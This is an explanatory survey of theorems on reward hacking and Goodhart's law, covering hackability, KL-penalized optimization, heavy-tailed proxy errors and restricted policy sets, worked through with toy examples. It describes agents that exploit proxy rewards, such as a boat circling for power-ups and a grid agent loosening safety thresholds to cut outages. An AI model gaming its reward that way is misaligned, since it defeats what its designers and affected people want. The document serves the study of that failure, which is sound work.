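# Reward-hacking and Goodhart theorems: do they hold for restricted policies, regularized optimization and light-tailed errors?

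## What do these theorems claim, and what would make one robust?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. Reward hacking is a failure in which the program earns a high reward without doing what its designers wanted. It happens because training optimizes a *proxy reward*, an imperfect stand-in for the *true reward*, or true utility, which is what the designers want to be high. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) cites a well-known case from a boat-racing video game. The designers wanted the boat to race, but it could also score by picking up power-ups, and it learned to spin in circles collecting them instead of following the track.

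The worry dates back at least to 1975, when the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote in an article on monetary policy that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. Goodhart's law is now usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ...". *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of exams, where marks track knowledge until the incentive to score well is strong enough that students cheat.

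Researchers have since tried to turn the saying into theorems. Skalse and colleagues proved that almost every proxy can be hacked if the program may adopt any policy. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that under some conditions the proxy can grow without limit while true utility ends up no higher than before training. Stating the assumptions behind both results requires a few definitions.

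### Policies and visit counts

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, and the probabilities that each action leads from one state to another. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. It is deterministic if it always picks the same action in a given state, and stochastic if it may randomize. Each step yields a reward, and a discount factor γ reduces the weight of later rewards by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ.

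The *visit counts* of a policy (also called its occupancy measure) are the expected discounted number of times it takes each action in each state. Write F(s, a) for the visit count of action a in state s, and R(s, a) for the reward. The expected reward of the policy π is then

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) · F(s, a),

with the sum running over all states and actions.

The boat race can be reduced to a single state with two actions, "follow the track" and "circle", and a discount factor γ of 0.9. The discounted steps add up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, so a boat that circles with probability p has discounted visit counts of 10p for circling and 10(1 − p) for following. If the true reward is 1 for following and 0 for circling, and the proxy reward is 1 for following and 3 for circling, then the expected true reward is 10 − 10p and the expected proxy reward is 10 + 20p. Raising p by 0.1 adds 2 to the expected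 proxy reward and subtracts 1 from the expected true reward, whatever p was before. These changes are constant because expected reward is linear in the visit counts, and much of the theory follows from this linearity.

With more states, visit counts no longer change in proportion to the action probabilities. In a corridor, a walker who tosses a coin once and keeps going in that direction has different visit counts from one who tosses a coin at every step, though both go left half the time on average. Karwowski and colleagues point out that the visit counts of all policies fill a convex polytope (a many-sided solid), which is the convex hull of the deterministic policies' points. Expected reward is still linear in the visit counts, so finding the best policy means maximizing a linear function over this polytope.

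### KL penalties and tails

Developers of language models commonly train them by reinforcement learning from human feedback. They fit a reward model to human judgments and use its output as the proxy. Kwa and colleagues write this proxy as U = V + X, where V is true utility and X is the error. Training begins from a *base policy* π₀, the model as it was before optimization, and developers usually charge the new policy for moving away from it. The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a single decision it is

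D(π‖π₀) = Σ π(a) · ln( π(a) / π₀(a) ),

the average log ratio of new to old probabilities, in units called nats. If the base boat circles half the time and the new one nine times in ten, the divergence is 0.9 · ln 1.8 + 0.1 · ln 0.2, or about 0.37 nats.

A *KL penalty* subtracts β times this divergence from the expected proxy reward. In a single decision, moving from 50% to 90% circling raises the expected proxy reward by 0.8, from 2 to 2.8. That gain exceeds the penalty of 0.37 at β = 1 but not the penalty of 1.10 at β = 3. When a best policy under the penalty exists, it is given by *exponential tilting*, which multiplies each base probability by exp(U/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. The boat then circles 66% of the time at β = 3 and 88% at β = 1, and this share approaches 100% as β shrinks toward zero.

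How well the penalty protects depends on how often the error X takes very large values. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential, and *light-tailed* otherwise. If the chance that an error exceeds x is e⁻ˣ, which is light-tailed, errors above 20 are about 22,000 times rarer than errors above 10. If the chance is 1/x², which is heavy-tailed, they are only four times rarer. With a heavy tail, huge errors are still uncommon, but a policy can produce them more often without moving far from the base.

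### Four claims that sound alike

"This proxy is unsafe to optimize" can mean at least four things, and the theorems do not all prove the same one.

The weakest claim is that the proxy and the true reward rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Skalse and colleagues call two rewards *hackable* on a set of policies if some change of policy within the set raises one reward and lowers the other, and unhackable otherwise. Unhackable pairs are of no interest if the rewards are *equivalent*, meaning they rank all the policies in the same order, or if one reward is *trivial*, meaning it gives every policy the same value. In their example, a robot cleans a house with three rooms that matter equally, but the proxy counts only the attic. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward, while cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen scores 0 and 2, so the pair is hackable.

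Skalse and colleagues chose such a strict test on purpose. Nobody can predict well which policies a deep-learning optimizer will pass through during training, so a guarantee has to cover all of them. As a result, the test also counts reversals that no optimizer would ever reach. For example, a dishwashing robot that solved climate change and left the plates dirty would score badly on its proxy and very well on the true reward, but training it to wash dishes is very unlikely to produce that behaviour. The paper itself calls hackability "far from a guarantee of hacking".

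Other theorems state that a class of proxies contains at least one bad one. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) considers researchers who accept any proxy that disagrees with human values on at most a set fraction of the possible states of the world. Its example is a railway junction whose two switches give four states, which humans value at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and, for the setting that makes two trains crash, 0. A proxy that copies the first three values but rates the crash at 1.0 is wrong about only one state in four, yet every optimizer that maximizes it strongly enough ends in the crash. The paper proves that when human values vary between states and rate no state as perfect, a proxy of this kind passes the test unless the researchers tolerate no disagreement at all. The result is exact, but it shows only that the test fails to exclude such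 proxies. A proxy that rates the second-best setting at 0.6 instead of 0.7 is also wrong about one state in four, but it is harmless because its optimum is still the best setting. The theorem doesn't establish how likely training is to produce either kind of proxy.

A stronger claim is that the optimum of a given proxy is bad, but whether it is bad depends on what it is compared with. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives an example with two goods, x and y, that compete for resources under the limit 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. True utility is x + y, but the proxy counts only x. Maximizing the proxy drives y to zero and x to about 4.25, so true utility is also about 4.25, compared with an attainable maximum of about 6.64. That is a loss for someone who started at x = y = 3, with a true utility of 6, but a small gain for someone who started at x = y = 2, with a true utility of 4.

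In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that theoretical work often compares outcomes only with the best possible one, which doesn't distinguish disappointing results from harmful ones. Their baseline is the value attained if nobody deploys the system, and they call any outcome below it detrimental. A robot knocking over a vase is detrimental but not catastrophic, so they add a lower reference point, the value of a very simple course of events unrelated to human preferences. They measure how catastrophic an outcome is by how far it falls from the baseline toward that point.

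The remaining claim, which most people have in mind when they quote Goodhart's law, is that true reward first rises and then falls as an optimizer raises the proxy. *Overoptimization* is the stage at which further gains in the proxy lower the true reward. The policies before and after any such fall are a misordered pair. But a misordered pair does not imply overoptimization, as the following example shows. Suppose a language model can give one of three answers to a question.

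| Answer | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 | 1 |
| Padded | 1 | 0 |
| Thorough | 3 | 3 |

The policy that always gives the plain answer and the policy that always gives the padded one are a misordered pair, so the two rewards are hackable. But the expected true reward still rises if we start from a base policy that gives each answer a third of the time and optimize the proxy under a KL penalty with decreasing β. It is 1.33 at the start, 2.03 at β = 2, 2.57 at β = 1 and 2.94 at β = 0.5, and it approaches 3 as β approaches 0. The expected true reward equals (1 + 3z³)/(1 + z + z³), where z = exp(1/β). This expression increases for every z above 1, so the true reward never falls as β decreases.

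The result is different if only the base policy changes, so that the model gives the padded answer 1% of the time, the thorough one once in a million, and the plain one otherwise. As β decreases, true reward first falls from 0.99 to about 0.81, near β = 0.28, because the padded answer gains weight well before the thorough one becomes common enough to matter. True reward then recovers, reaching 1.88 at β = 0.2 and approaching 3 as β approaches 0. True reward can therefore fall on the way to the best available policy. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) describes a related problem in policy-gradient training, which adjusts a policy in small steps toward higher reward. The policy can stall near a poor output with a middling proxy reward, even though the best output has a higher proxy reward.

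### Robustness analysis

All of these theorems are true under their assumptions, but how informative they are about a real training run depends on which assumptions their conclusions need. Population biologists had the same problem with simplified models. Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, proposed treating one problem with several models that simplify it in different ways. Levins called a result that all the models imply a "robust theorem" and wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". An example of a result that fails this test comes from a standard growth equation, which implies that a population with a higher intrinsic growth rate will on average be smaller. Adding one term for outside predation can reverse this result, and Levins declined to treat it as a biological fact.

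Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, made the procedure explicit: find a result that many models share, find the structure in them that produces it, interpret that structure as a description of something in the world, and then learn which disturbances stop the structure from producing the result. In Weisberg's example, the simplest equations for predators and prey predict endless regular oscillations, which disappear once the model limits how dense the prey can become. The equations also predict that a pesticide that kills both species leaves more prey per predator than before, and this prediction survives that change and others. The philosophers Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober had objected that agreement among models is no evidence of truth if all the models are false. Weisberg replied that the analysis yields only a conditional, "if this structure is present, then, other things equal,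 that property follows", and that applying it to a real system requires further reason to think the structure is there. Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni defend a version from economics, *derivational robustness*, in which theorists swap one unrealistic assumption for another and see whether they can still derive the result. This is the version that fits theorems about reward. Even after a proof settles what heavy-tailed errors do to a KL penalty, researchers still have to measure whether a particular reward model has them.

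The assumptions to vary are those about the policies, the optimizer and the error. A theorem may cover all stochastic policies, only those close to optimal, or a finite list. Optimizers differ in form, since a developer can penalize KL divergence, stop training early or accept any output above a threshold. They also differ in strength, which can decide the outcome. In a hypothetical case from *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), a coding agent maintains a power grid's software, and its proxy reward depends on the number of outages and on simulation tests. An agent acting at random would do little harm because it would rarely get a change accepted. A very capable agent could reduce the number of outages by loosening the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, and so risk a far larger blackout.

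The error can vary in its size, its tails and its dependence on true utility. In the table of three answers, the error is −1 for the plain answer, +1 for the padded one and 0 for the thorough one, so an answer's true utility determines its error. Kwa and colleagues need to assume that error and true utility are independent to prove that a KL penalty leads to high utility when errors are light-tailed, and they think real reward models probably violate this assumption. Their proof that the penalty can fail when errors are heavy-tailed doesn't require it.

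## Why is almost every proxy reward hackable when all stochastic policies are allowed?

Hackability depends only on how two rewards rank policies. If J₁(π) and J₂(π) are the expected rewards of a policy π under the rewards R₁ and R₂, the pair is hackable in the sense of Skalse and colleagues when the policy set contains policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

An unhackable pair may still differ over ties, since one reward can rank π′ above π while the other gives them the same value.

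Many designers would accept a proxy that omits some details of the true reward but never contradicts it. Skalse and colleagues call such a proxy a *simplification*. R₂ simplifies R₁ if it never reverses a strict preference of R₁, keeps every tie, and turns at least one strict preference into a tie. A trivial reward can meet this definition by turning every preference into a tie, but then an optimizer has no basis for choosing one policy over another. An equivalent reward is safe but omits nothing. A useful simplification would have to turn some strict preferences into ties and keep others.

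Their Theorem 1 rules this out for large policy sets. If a policy set contains an open set, then any two rewards that are unhackable and non-trivial on the policy set are also equivalent on it. A set of policies is open if, starting from any policy in it, every small enough change to the action probabilities gives another policy in the set. The set of all stochastic policies contains an open set, namely the policies that give every action a positive probability. So when all stochastic policies are allowed, a non-trivial proxy for a non-trivial true reward either ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does or is hackable. (The paper's abstract leaves out the equivalent case and says that one of the two rewards must be constant. The theorem itself includes it.)

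### An example with three actions

Suppose a delivery robot makes a single decision about a parcel, and the proxy records only whether it delivered the parcel.

| Action | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| A: keep the parcel | 0 | 0 |
| B: leave it out in the rain | 1 | 3 |
| C: hand it to the customer | 3 | 3 |

If the robot must always take the same action, the proxy is a simplification: it ranks A last, as the true reward does, but gives B and C the same reward. A robot that can randomize, however, could pick A half the time and C half the time, for an expected reward of 1.5 under both the proxy and the true reward. Switching from that policy to B raises the proxy reward from 1.5 to 3 but lowers the true reward from 1.5 to 1, so the pair is hackable.

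Ranking the three actions in the same order is no longer enough to prevent hacking, because with randomization the distances between their rewards also matter. In true reward, B lies a third of the way from A to C, but the proxy gives B the same reward as C. Any policy that mixes only A and C, and picks C with a probability between 1/3 and 1, is therefore better than B in true reward and worse in proxy reward. The proxy avoids this only if it also puts B a third of the way from A to C. Decision theorists use gambles in the same way to infer a person's utility function from their choices. This method determines everything about the function except its zero point and unit.

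### The proof when policies can use the past

The general proof is short if policies may depend on history as well as the current state. Suppose R₁ and R₂ are unhackable and neither is trivial. Let π₁ maximize J₁ and π₂ maximize J₂. If neither policy maximized both, π₁ would have a higher J₁ than π₂, and π₂ would have a higher J₂ than π₁, so R₁ and R₂ would be hackable. Therefore at least one of the two policies, which we call π*, maximizes both J₁ and J₂. By the same reasoning, some policy π⊥ minimizes both.

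The agent can toss a weighted coin once, at the start, and then follow π* throughout with probability λ and π⊥ throughout otherwise. As λ goes from 0 to 1, both expected rewards rise linearly from their minimum to their maximum. Any policy π therefore has the same expected R₁ as the mixture with some weight α, and the same expected R₂ as the mixture with some weight β. If α is smaller than β, a mixture with a weight between them has higher expected R₁ than π but lower expected R₂, so the pair is hackable. If α is larger, the same argument applies with the rewards swapped. If the pair is unhackable, α must therefore equal β for every policy, which means the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

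For the delivery robot, C maximizes both rewards and A minimizes both. The policy that always chooses B has α = 1/3 under the true reward and β = 1 under the proxy. The even mix of A and C has a weight of 1/2, which lies between α and β.

### The proof for stationary policies

A stationary policy depends only on the current state, so its actions can't depend on the result of an earlier coin toss. Averaging the action probabilities of two stationary policies doesn't solve the problem, because this generally doesn't average their visit counts, as with the walker in the corridor. Skalse and colleagues instead work directly with the visit counts.

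The first step of the proof is to show that the visit counts of an open set of policies fill a solid region. Every policy in an open set gives each action a positive probability, so it visits every state. Dividing the visit count F(s, a) by the total visits to s then recovers the probability of action a in state s, so no two of these policies share the same visit counts. Policies and visit counts also have the same dimension. With |S| states and |A| actions, a policy has |S|(|A| − 1) free numbers, because the probabilities in each state must sum to one. Visit counts have |S||A| entries but obey one constraint per state, since visits to a state must match the discounted arrivals there, which also leaves |S|(|A| − 1) free numbers. A continuous one-to-one map between spaces of equal dimension carries open sets to open sets, by a topology theorem called invariance of domain. So from any point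 in the region, a small enough step in any direction the constraints allow leads to the visit counts of another policy in the set.

Next, take any two policies that tie under R₁. The aim is to show that they also tie under R₂.

1. Choose a point inside the solid region and shrink the two policies' visit counts toward it until both lie inside the region as well. Expected reward is linear in visit counts, so the two shrunken points still tie under R₁.
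2. Through one of these points runs a flat surface on which expected R₁ is constant, and another on which expected R₂ is constant. If the surfaces were different, they would cross there, and between them would lie a wedge of points with more R₁ and less R₂. Because the region is solid, some points in the wedge are the visit counts of actual policies, which would make the pair hackable. So the surfaces coincide.
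3. The other shrunken point lies on the R₁ surface, and therefore on the R₂ surface. The two points tie under R₂, and by linearity so do the original policies.

Swapping the rewards in the argument shows that every tie under R₂ is also a tie under R₁. The two rewards therefore have the same ties and no reversals, so they rank all policies identically.

For the delivery robot, the solid region is a triangle with corners A, B and C, and the flat surfaces are lines. The directions in which the two rewards increase fastest differ by about 41 degrees, so from any policy inside the triangle, about 11% of all directions (41 degrees out of 360) raise the proxy and lower the true reward. For example, moving a probability of 0.01 from A to B and another 0.01 from C to B adds 0.03 to the proxy and takes 0.01 from the true reward. Starting from a better policy or taking smaller steps doesn't get rid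 of these directions.

### Which proxies escape

The only non-trivial proxies that escape are the equivalent ones, and a designer has little freedom in choosing them. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) restates a result of Skalse and Abate that lists every change to a reward that keeps the ranking of all policies. There are three:

- multiplying the reward by a positive constant;
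- moving reward between the possible next states of an action without changing the action's expected reward;
- *potential shaping*, which assigns a number Φ to each state and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward at each step.

Over a whole run, the shaping terms cancel except for −Φ of the starting state, so shaping shifts the value of every policy by the same amount. It can make learning faster, but it can't remove a difference in value between two policies.

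"Almost every" means that a proxy drawn at random from a continuous distribution over rewards has zero probability of being trivial or equivalent to the true reward. In an environment with 10 states and 4 actions, for example, a reward consists of 40 numbers, but the proxies equivalent to a given true reward have only 11 degrees of freedom, ten from the potentials and one from the scale. The trivial rewards have ten. The one exception is an environment with a single state and two actions, such as the boat race in its reduced form. Policies there lie along a line, so a non-trivial proxy orders them either exactly as the true reward does or in reverse.

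### Replacing linearity with gradients

The proof relies on expected reward being linear in visit counts, but *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) shows that the conclusion holds without linearity. The paper studies world models, which are learned predictions of the state that will follow each action. An agent that plans with a world model may have the right reward and still choose bad actions because the predictions are wrong. The paper calls two transition models *exploitable* if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. This is the definition of hackability with transition models in place of rewards.

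The old proof doesn't carry over, because expected reward isn't linear in the transition probabilities. For example, suppose a machine earns 1 per step until it breaks. A careful action never breaks it, and a careless action breaks it with probability 0.01. A policy that is careless with probability p then has an expected reward of

J(p) = 1 / (1 − γ(1 − 0.01p)).

This is a ratio of polynomials in p. The paper proves that expected reward in every finite environment is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities. Such functions are smooth, and if an equation between them holds on a small open set of policies, it holds for all policies that give every action a positive probability.

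The new proof compares gradients. At each policy, the gradient of a value function is the direction in which a small change to the action probabilities raises expected reward fastest. If the gradients of the two value functions point in different directions, even opposite ones, at some policy in the open set, some small step raises one value and lowers the other. Otherwise the gradients point the same way throughout the open set, and by rigidity they do so for all policies that give every action a positive probability. The paper shows that any two of these policies with the same first value are connected by a path that keeps that value constant. The second value is also constant along this path, so it is a function of the first. Because the gradients point the same way, this function is increasing, and the two values rank all policies alike.

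When the two value functions come from different rewards in the same environment, this is the theorem of Skalse and colleagues. When they come from different transition models, it implies that a world model is exploitable unless the model and the real environment rank all policies the same way or one of them gives every policy the same value. The paper also converts any case of exploitation into one of hacking by using the difference between the two policies' visit counts as a second reward. The reverse conversion isn't always possible, because if neither the reward nor the policies depend on the state, an error about transitions changes nothing, although two rewards can still conflict.

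The paper replaces linearity with a weaker assumption and still derives the impossibility, which is a good example of what Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni call derivational robustness. But both proofs still assume finitely many states and actions, and a policy set that contains an open set. They also use the same yes-or-no definition of failure, which *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* itself calls "binary and restrictive".

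### Is the definition too strict?

Skalse and colleagues describe their definition as "strict, arguably too strict". One reason is that it is symmetric, so it also counts cases like the dishwashing robot that solves climate change, which an optimizer is unlikely to choose because their proxy reward is low. Counting only changes that raise the proxy would make no difference, because switching between any two misordered policies raises the proxy in one direction. Skalse and colleagues also think that policies with low proxy reward and high true reward are not always harmless. If such a policy is simple, training may find it early. The developers would see good results and come to trust the proxy, and further optimization would then lower the true reward.

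The definition also ignores the size of the proxy's error and of the resulting loss. If the delivery robot's proxy were (0, 1.01, 3) instead of (0, 3, 3), it would be wrong only about B, and only by 0.01, but the pair would still be hackable. A policy that picks C 33.5% of the time and A otherwise has an expected reward of 1.005 under both the proxy and the true reward. Switching to always picking B raises the proxy reward to 1.01 and lowers the true reward to 1, a loss of 0.005. The best policy under this proxy is still to hand over every parcel.

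Marklund and colleagues offer a way to grade such losses. Their scale runs from the no-deployment baseline, V∅, down to their lower reference point, V⊥. Performance V is η-catastrophic, for η between 0 and 1, if

V ≤ ηV⊥ + (1 − η)V∅.

In the paper's example, people gradually move the state of a grid toward a spot they like. With the paper's settings, the baseline is about 7.8 and the lower reference point is 0. An agent that achieves 7.7 has fallen about 1% of the way from the baseline to the lower reference point, and one that achieves 3.9 has fallen halfway. Both drops count the same under the definition of hackability.

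Skalse and colleagues suggest counting a misordered pair only if its true rewards differ by more than some threshold ε. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* works out a version of this for transition models, in which a reversal counts only if the gap exceeds ε under both models. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to any outcome of a single action. No reversal counts as long as the effective planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is at most

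H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

For δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, the safe horizon is 11 steps. The example of the machine that can break shows why the horizon matters. Suppose the world model confuses the careful action with the careless one, an error of only 0.01 in each prediction. At γ = 0.9 the careful policy is really worth 10 and the careless one about 9.2. At γ = 0.99 they are worth 100 and about 50. The model swaps these values, so an agent that trusts it loses less than a tenth of the attainable reward in the first case and about half in the second. The paper proves that no two models with this δ can rank a pair of policies in opposite orders with both gaps larger than they are here. The reward lost in the real environment can still be larger, because the bound limits only the smaller of the two gaps.

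A similar bound for rewards follows by the same reasoning. Suppose the proxy is never wrong by more than c for any action in any state. If the proxy and the true reward then rank two policies in opposite orders, the gap between the policies is at most c/(1 − γ) under at least one of the two rewards. But this bound requires a limit on the worst error, and *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) finds that in many realistic cases of reward hacking the proxy and the true reward differ by arbitrarily large amounts in some states.

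The most important gap is that the definition leaves out the optimizer. In the delivery robot example, if the base policy picks each action a third of the time, optimization under a KL penalty keeps B and C equally likely, so true reward rises from 1.33 toward 2 and never falls. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* gives more general reasons why training may avoid the bad pairs. It analyses policy-gradient training in a simplified setting with a single prompt, exact gradients and very small steps. Outputs whose proxy reward is below the base policy's average generally don't gain probability, so errors in their proxy rewards usually do no harm unless one of these outputs is actually the best. Errors for outputs that are very unlikely under the base policy also have little effect, although the paper's guarantee requires the outputs' initial probability to shrink exponentially with the length of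 training.

Some errors in a proxy reward even help training. Suppose a mediocre output is more likely than the best one at the start. Giving the mediocre output a proxy reward below its true reward can keep training from stalling near it, so true reward rises faster than it would if training used the true reward itself. The theorem would still class nearly all such helpful proxies as hackable.

Laidlaw and colleagues go further and call the requirement of unhackability "clearly too restrictive". They argue that a definition of reward hacking should also separate reasonable proxies from rewards that nobody would use as a proxy. Optimizing the negative of the true reward, for example, makes things worse, but it would be odd to call that hacking. They also want a threshold below which a result counts as hacked, since a mediocre result isn't necessarily hacking. Their own definition uses the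 base policy for both purposes. A proxy must correlate with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits, and hacking occurs if optimizing the proxy leaves true reward lower than under the base policy. The delivery robot's proxy has a correlation of 0.76 with the true reward if the base policy picks each action a third of the time. By this definition, a robot that ends up leaving every parcel in the rain has hacked its proxy, because its true reward of 1 is below the base policy's 1.33. A robot that ends up splitting evenly between B and C has not hacked it.

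Another option is to judge a proxy only by the policy that maximizes it. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, call a proxy misspecified if that policy earns less true reward than the best available policy. They point out that correcting the proxy on a few transitions may be enough to recover the best performance, even if the original proxy led to very bad policies. The repaired proxy is still hackable under the theorem unless it is equivalent to the true reward.

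These definitions are closer to what people usually mean by reward hacking, but they judge a proxy only by the best policy or by the policy that one training run produced, and that judgment may not hold for a different optimizer. Skalse and colleagues cite a case where better tuning of a standard algorithm led a simulated running robot to do cartwheels, with scores so far above earlier ones that they broke the simulator. They wanted a guarantee that covers even surprises like this, which an unhackable proxy would provide. The theorem shows that this guarantee is too demanding, since it requires a proxy that ranks every policy as the true reward does.

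A proxy without the guarantee may still work well. Skalse and colleagues report that Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt built flawed proxies for nine settings and that optimizing them led to reward hacking in five. The theorem covers only finite environments, but all nine proxies would presumably fail its standard. Skalse and colleagues also acknowledge that developers have so far usually been able to avoid reward hacking with some care.

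They nevertheless draw a strong conclusion about rewards learned from human feedback, which they call "almost certainly hackable, and so cannot be safely optimized". The theorem supports the first half of that claim, because a learned reward will practically never be exactly equivalent to the true one. The second half also requires that optimization is likely to reach a misordered pair and that the loss will be large enough to matter, and the theorem establishes neither. Their practical advice is more modest and doesn't depend on these premises. They recommend using a learned reward to train a policy in a safe, controlled setting, then checking the policy itself before deploying it.

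Skalse and colleagues also apply the result to rewards that describe one narrow task but not people's broader values. If the broader values are the true reward and the narrow task is the proxy, the two are hackable unless they rank all policies alike. They infer that a reward must encode broad human values or risk being hacked. Because encoding those values may be intractable, they suggest limiting the set of policies, limiting the optimization, or using methods such as imitation learning that don't maximize a reward.

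## Does restricting the set of policies make an unhackable proxy possible?

The impossibility theorem applies to any policy set that contains an open set, so one way to avoid it is to consider only the policies that training might produce. Some restrictions that seem severe do not help at all. Others make unhackable proxies possible, but these proxies can differ only a little from the true reward.

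### Near-optimal, nearly deterministic and nearby policies

Skalse and colleagues examine two restricted sets of policies. The first contains all *ε-suboptimal* policies, whose expected reward is within ε of the best attainable. The second contains all *δ-deterministic* policies, which in every state pick some action with a probability of at least δ. Their Corollary 2 states that for every ε above 0 and every δ below 1, if two rewards are unhackable and non-trivial on either set, they are equivalent on that set.

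The proof finds an open set of policies inside each set. For the policies within ε of the optimum, it starts from an optimal policy and makes it choose at random a small fraction of the time. Expected reward changes continuously with the action probabilities, so if the fraction is small enough, the new policy and every policy close enough to it are within ε of the optimum. For the δ-deterministic set, the same argument starts from a deterministic policy.

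The delivery robot's true rewards were 0 for keeping the parcel (A), 1 for leaving it in the rain (B) and 3 for handing it over (C), while its proxy gave 0, 3 and 3. Suppose we allow only policies whose expected proxy reward is within 0.1 of the maximum. One of them hands over the parcel 97% of the time and keeps it otherwise, which is worth 2.91 under both rewards. Another always leaves the parcel in the rain. Switching from the first to the second raises the proxy by 0.09 and lowers the true reward by 1.91. Both policies are also nearly deterministic. Because the proxy gives B and C the same reward, a 3% chance of choosing A is enough to make it rank the worse policy higher. Requiring policies to be within ε of the maximum true reward would limit any loss to ε, but checking this requires knowing the true reward, which would leave the designer little need for a proxy.

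This happens only if the amount of randomness can vary. If the robot must act uniformly at random exactly 3% of the time and otherwise take one fixed action, it has only three policies, and the proxy is again a simplification.

Staying close to the base policy doesn't help either. If the base policy gives every action a positive probability, the KL divergence from it is zero at the base policy and changes continuously around it. The set of policies whose divergence is below some limit, called a "KL ball", therefore contains every policy close enough to the base, so it contains an open set however small the limit.

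For example, if the delivery robot's base policy picks each action a third of the time, the small step from earlier moves 0.01 of probability from A to B and another 0.01 from C to B. This raises the proxy and lowers the true reward, but the new policy is only 0.0009 nats from the base. A step a tenth as large still raises the proxy and lowers the true reward, with about a hundredth of the divergence. An optimizer under a KL penalty wouldn't take this step, but the proxy is hackable as long as the step exists.

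If the base policy never takes some action, any policy that takes it has infinite divergence and lies outside the ball. The same argument then applies to the environment without that action.

### Finite policy sets

The result is different for finite policy sets, such as the set of all deterministic policies. Theorem 2 of Skalse and colleagues states that for any such set and any true reward, some non-trivial proxy is unhackable but not equivalent to the true reward. The original version of the theorem requires only that at least two policies in the set have different visit counts.

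The proof treats each policy as a point whose coordinates are its visit counts. A reward is a direction in this space, and policies that lie farther in that direction rank higher. If we gradually rotate the true reward until it points the opposite way, every strict preference reverses, but each must first become a tie. Because there are finitely many policies, there is a first moment when some strict preference becomes a tie. No preference has reversed by then, so the reward at that moment is the proxy we need, provided that it isn't trivial.

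Suppose the delivery robot has only its three deterministic policies, and we raise the reward for B from its true value in (0, 1, 3). The ranking stays the same until B reaches 3 and ties with C, which gives the proxy (0, 3, 3). If the robot may randomize freely, there is no point at which the only change is a tie, because even the smallest increase in B's reward reverses the order of some pair of policies that were close in value.

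The proof needs a route from the true reward to its negative that avoids trivial rewards, and such a route doesn't always exist. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds the missing condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. With only two policies, the true reward contains a single preference, and turning it into a tie makes the reward trivial. The same can happen with more policies. If the boat from the racing game may circle 0%, 50% or 100% of the time, the visit counts of its three policies lie on a line, so any reward must rank the policies in that order, in reverse, or all equal.

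The original proof by Skalse and colleagues counted independent visit-count vectors when it should have counted independent differences between them. Two policies have two independent vectors but only one difference. A reward is trivial if it gives zero to every difference between two policies' visit counts, which is one linear equation for each independent difference. With one equation, the trivial rewards form a hyperplane, and the true reward and its negative lie on opposite sides, so every path between them must cross it. With two equations, the trivial rewards form a smaller subspace that a path can avoid, just as a path through a room can go around a pole but not through a wall.

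*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls this a minor oversight, and it matters for the set of all deterministic policies only if the environment has one state and two actions.

Corollary 3 of Skalse and colleagues has the same gap. Under the corollary, the true reward has a non-trivial simplification whenever a finite set has at least two policies and no two have the same true reward. This is false for exactly two policies, since the only possible tie is trivial. It is also false for the boat's three policies and for any other set on a line.

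### When a simplification exists

The proxy in Theorem 2 may break ties in the true reward, whereas a simplification must keep them. In the cleaning robot example, each of the eight policies is a fixed choice of which of the three rooms to clean, and its reward is the sum of the values of those rooms. Suppose the rooms are worth 1 each. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, but Skalse and colleagues note that a proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is not. A policy that scores higher on the second proxy cleans at least one more of those two rooms, which makes up for skipping the kitchen. This proxy breaks ties because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning only the kitchen, although both have a true reward of 1.

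This proxy still isn't a simplification, because it prefers cleaning the attic to cleaning the kitchen, and the true reward ranks these equally. The true reward here has no non-trivial simplification. A proxy that keeps all of the true reward's ties must value the three rooms equally, so it is equivalent to the true reward, reverses it, or is trivial.

If the rooms are instead worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that counts rooms is a simplification. Any two rooms are worth at least 2.5, which is more than any single room. But if the kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy is hackable, because it prefers cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, to cleaning the kitchen alone. Skalse and colleagues found no simple rule about which details a designer can safely ignore. For this robot, the only general test is to compare every pair of room choices.

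Theorem 3 gives an exact condition for finite sets. Let n be the number of independent directions in which the policies' visit counts differ, and let k be the number of independent directions in which policies with the same true reward differ. Then a non-trivial simplification exists exactly when

k ≤ n − 2.

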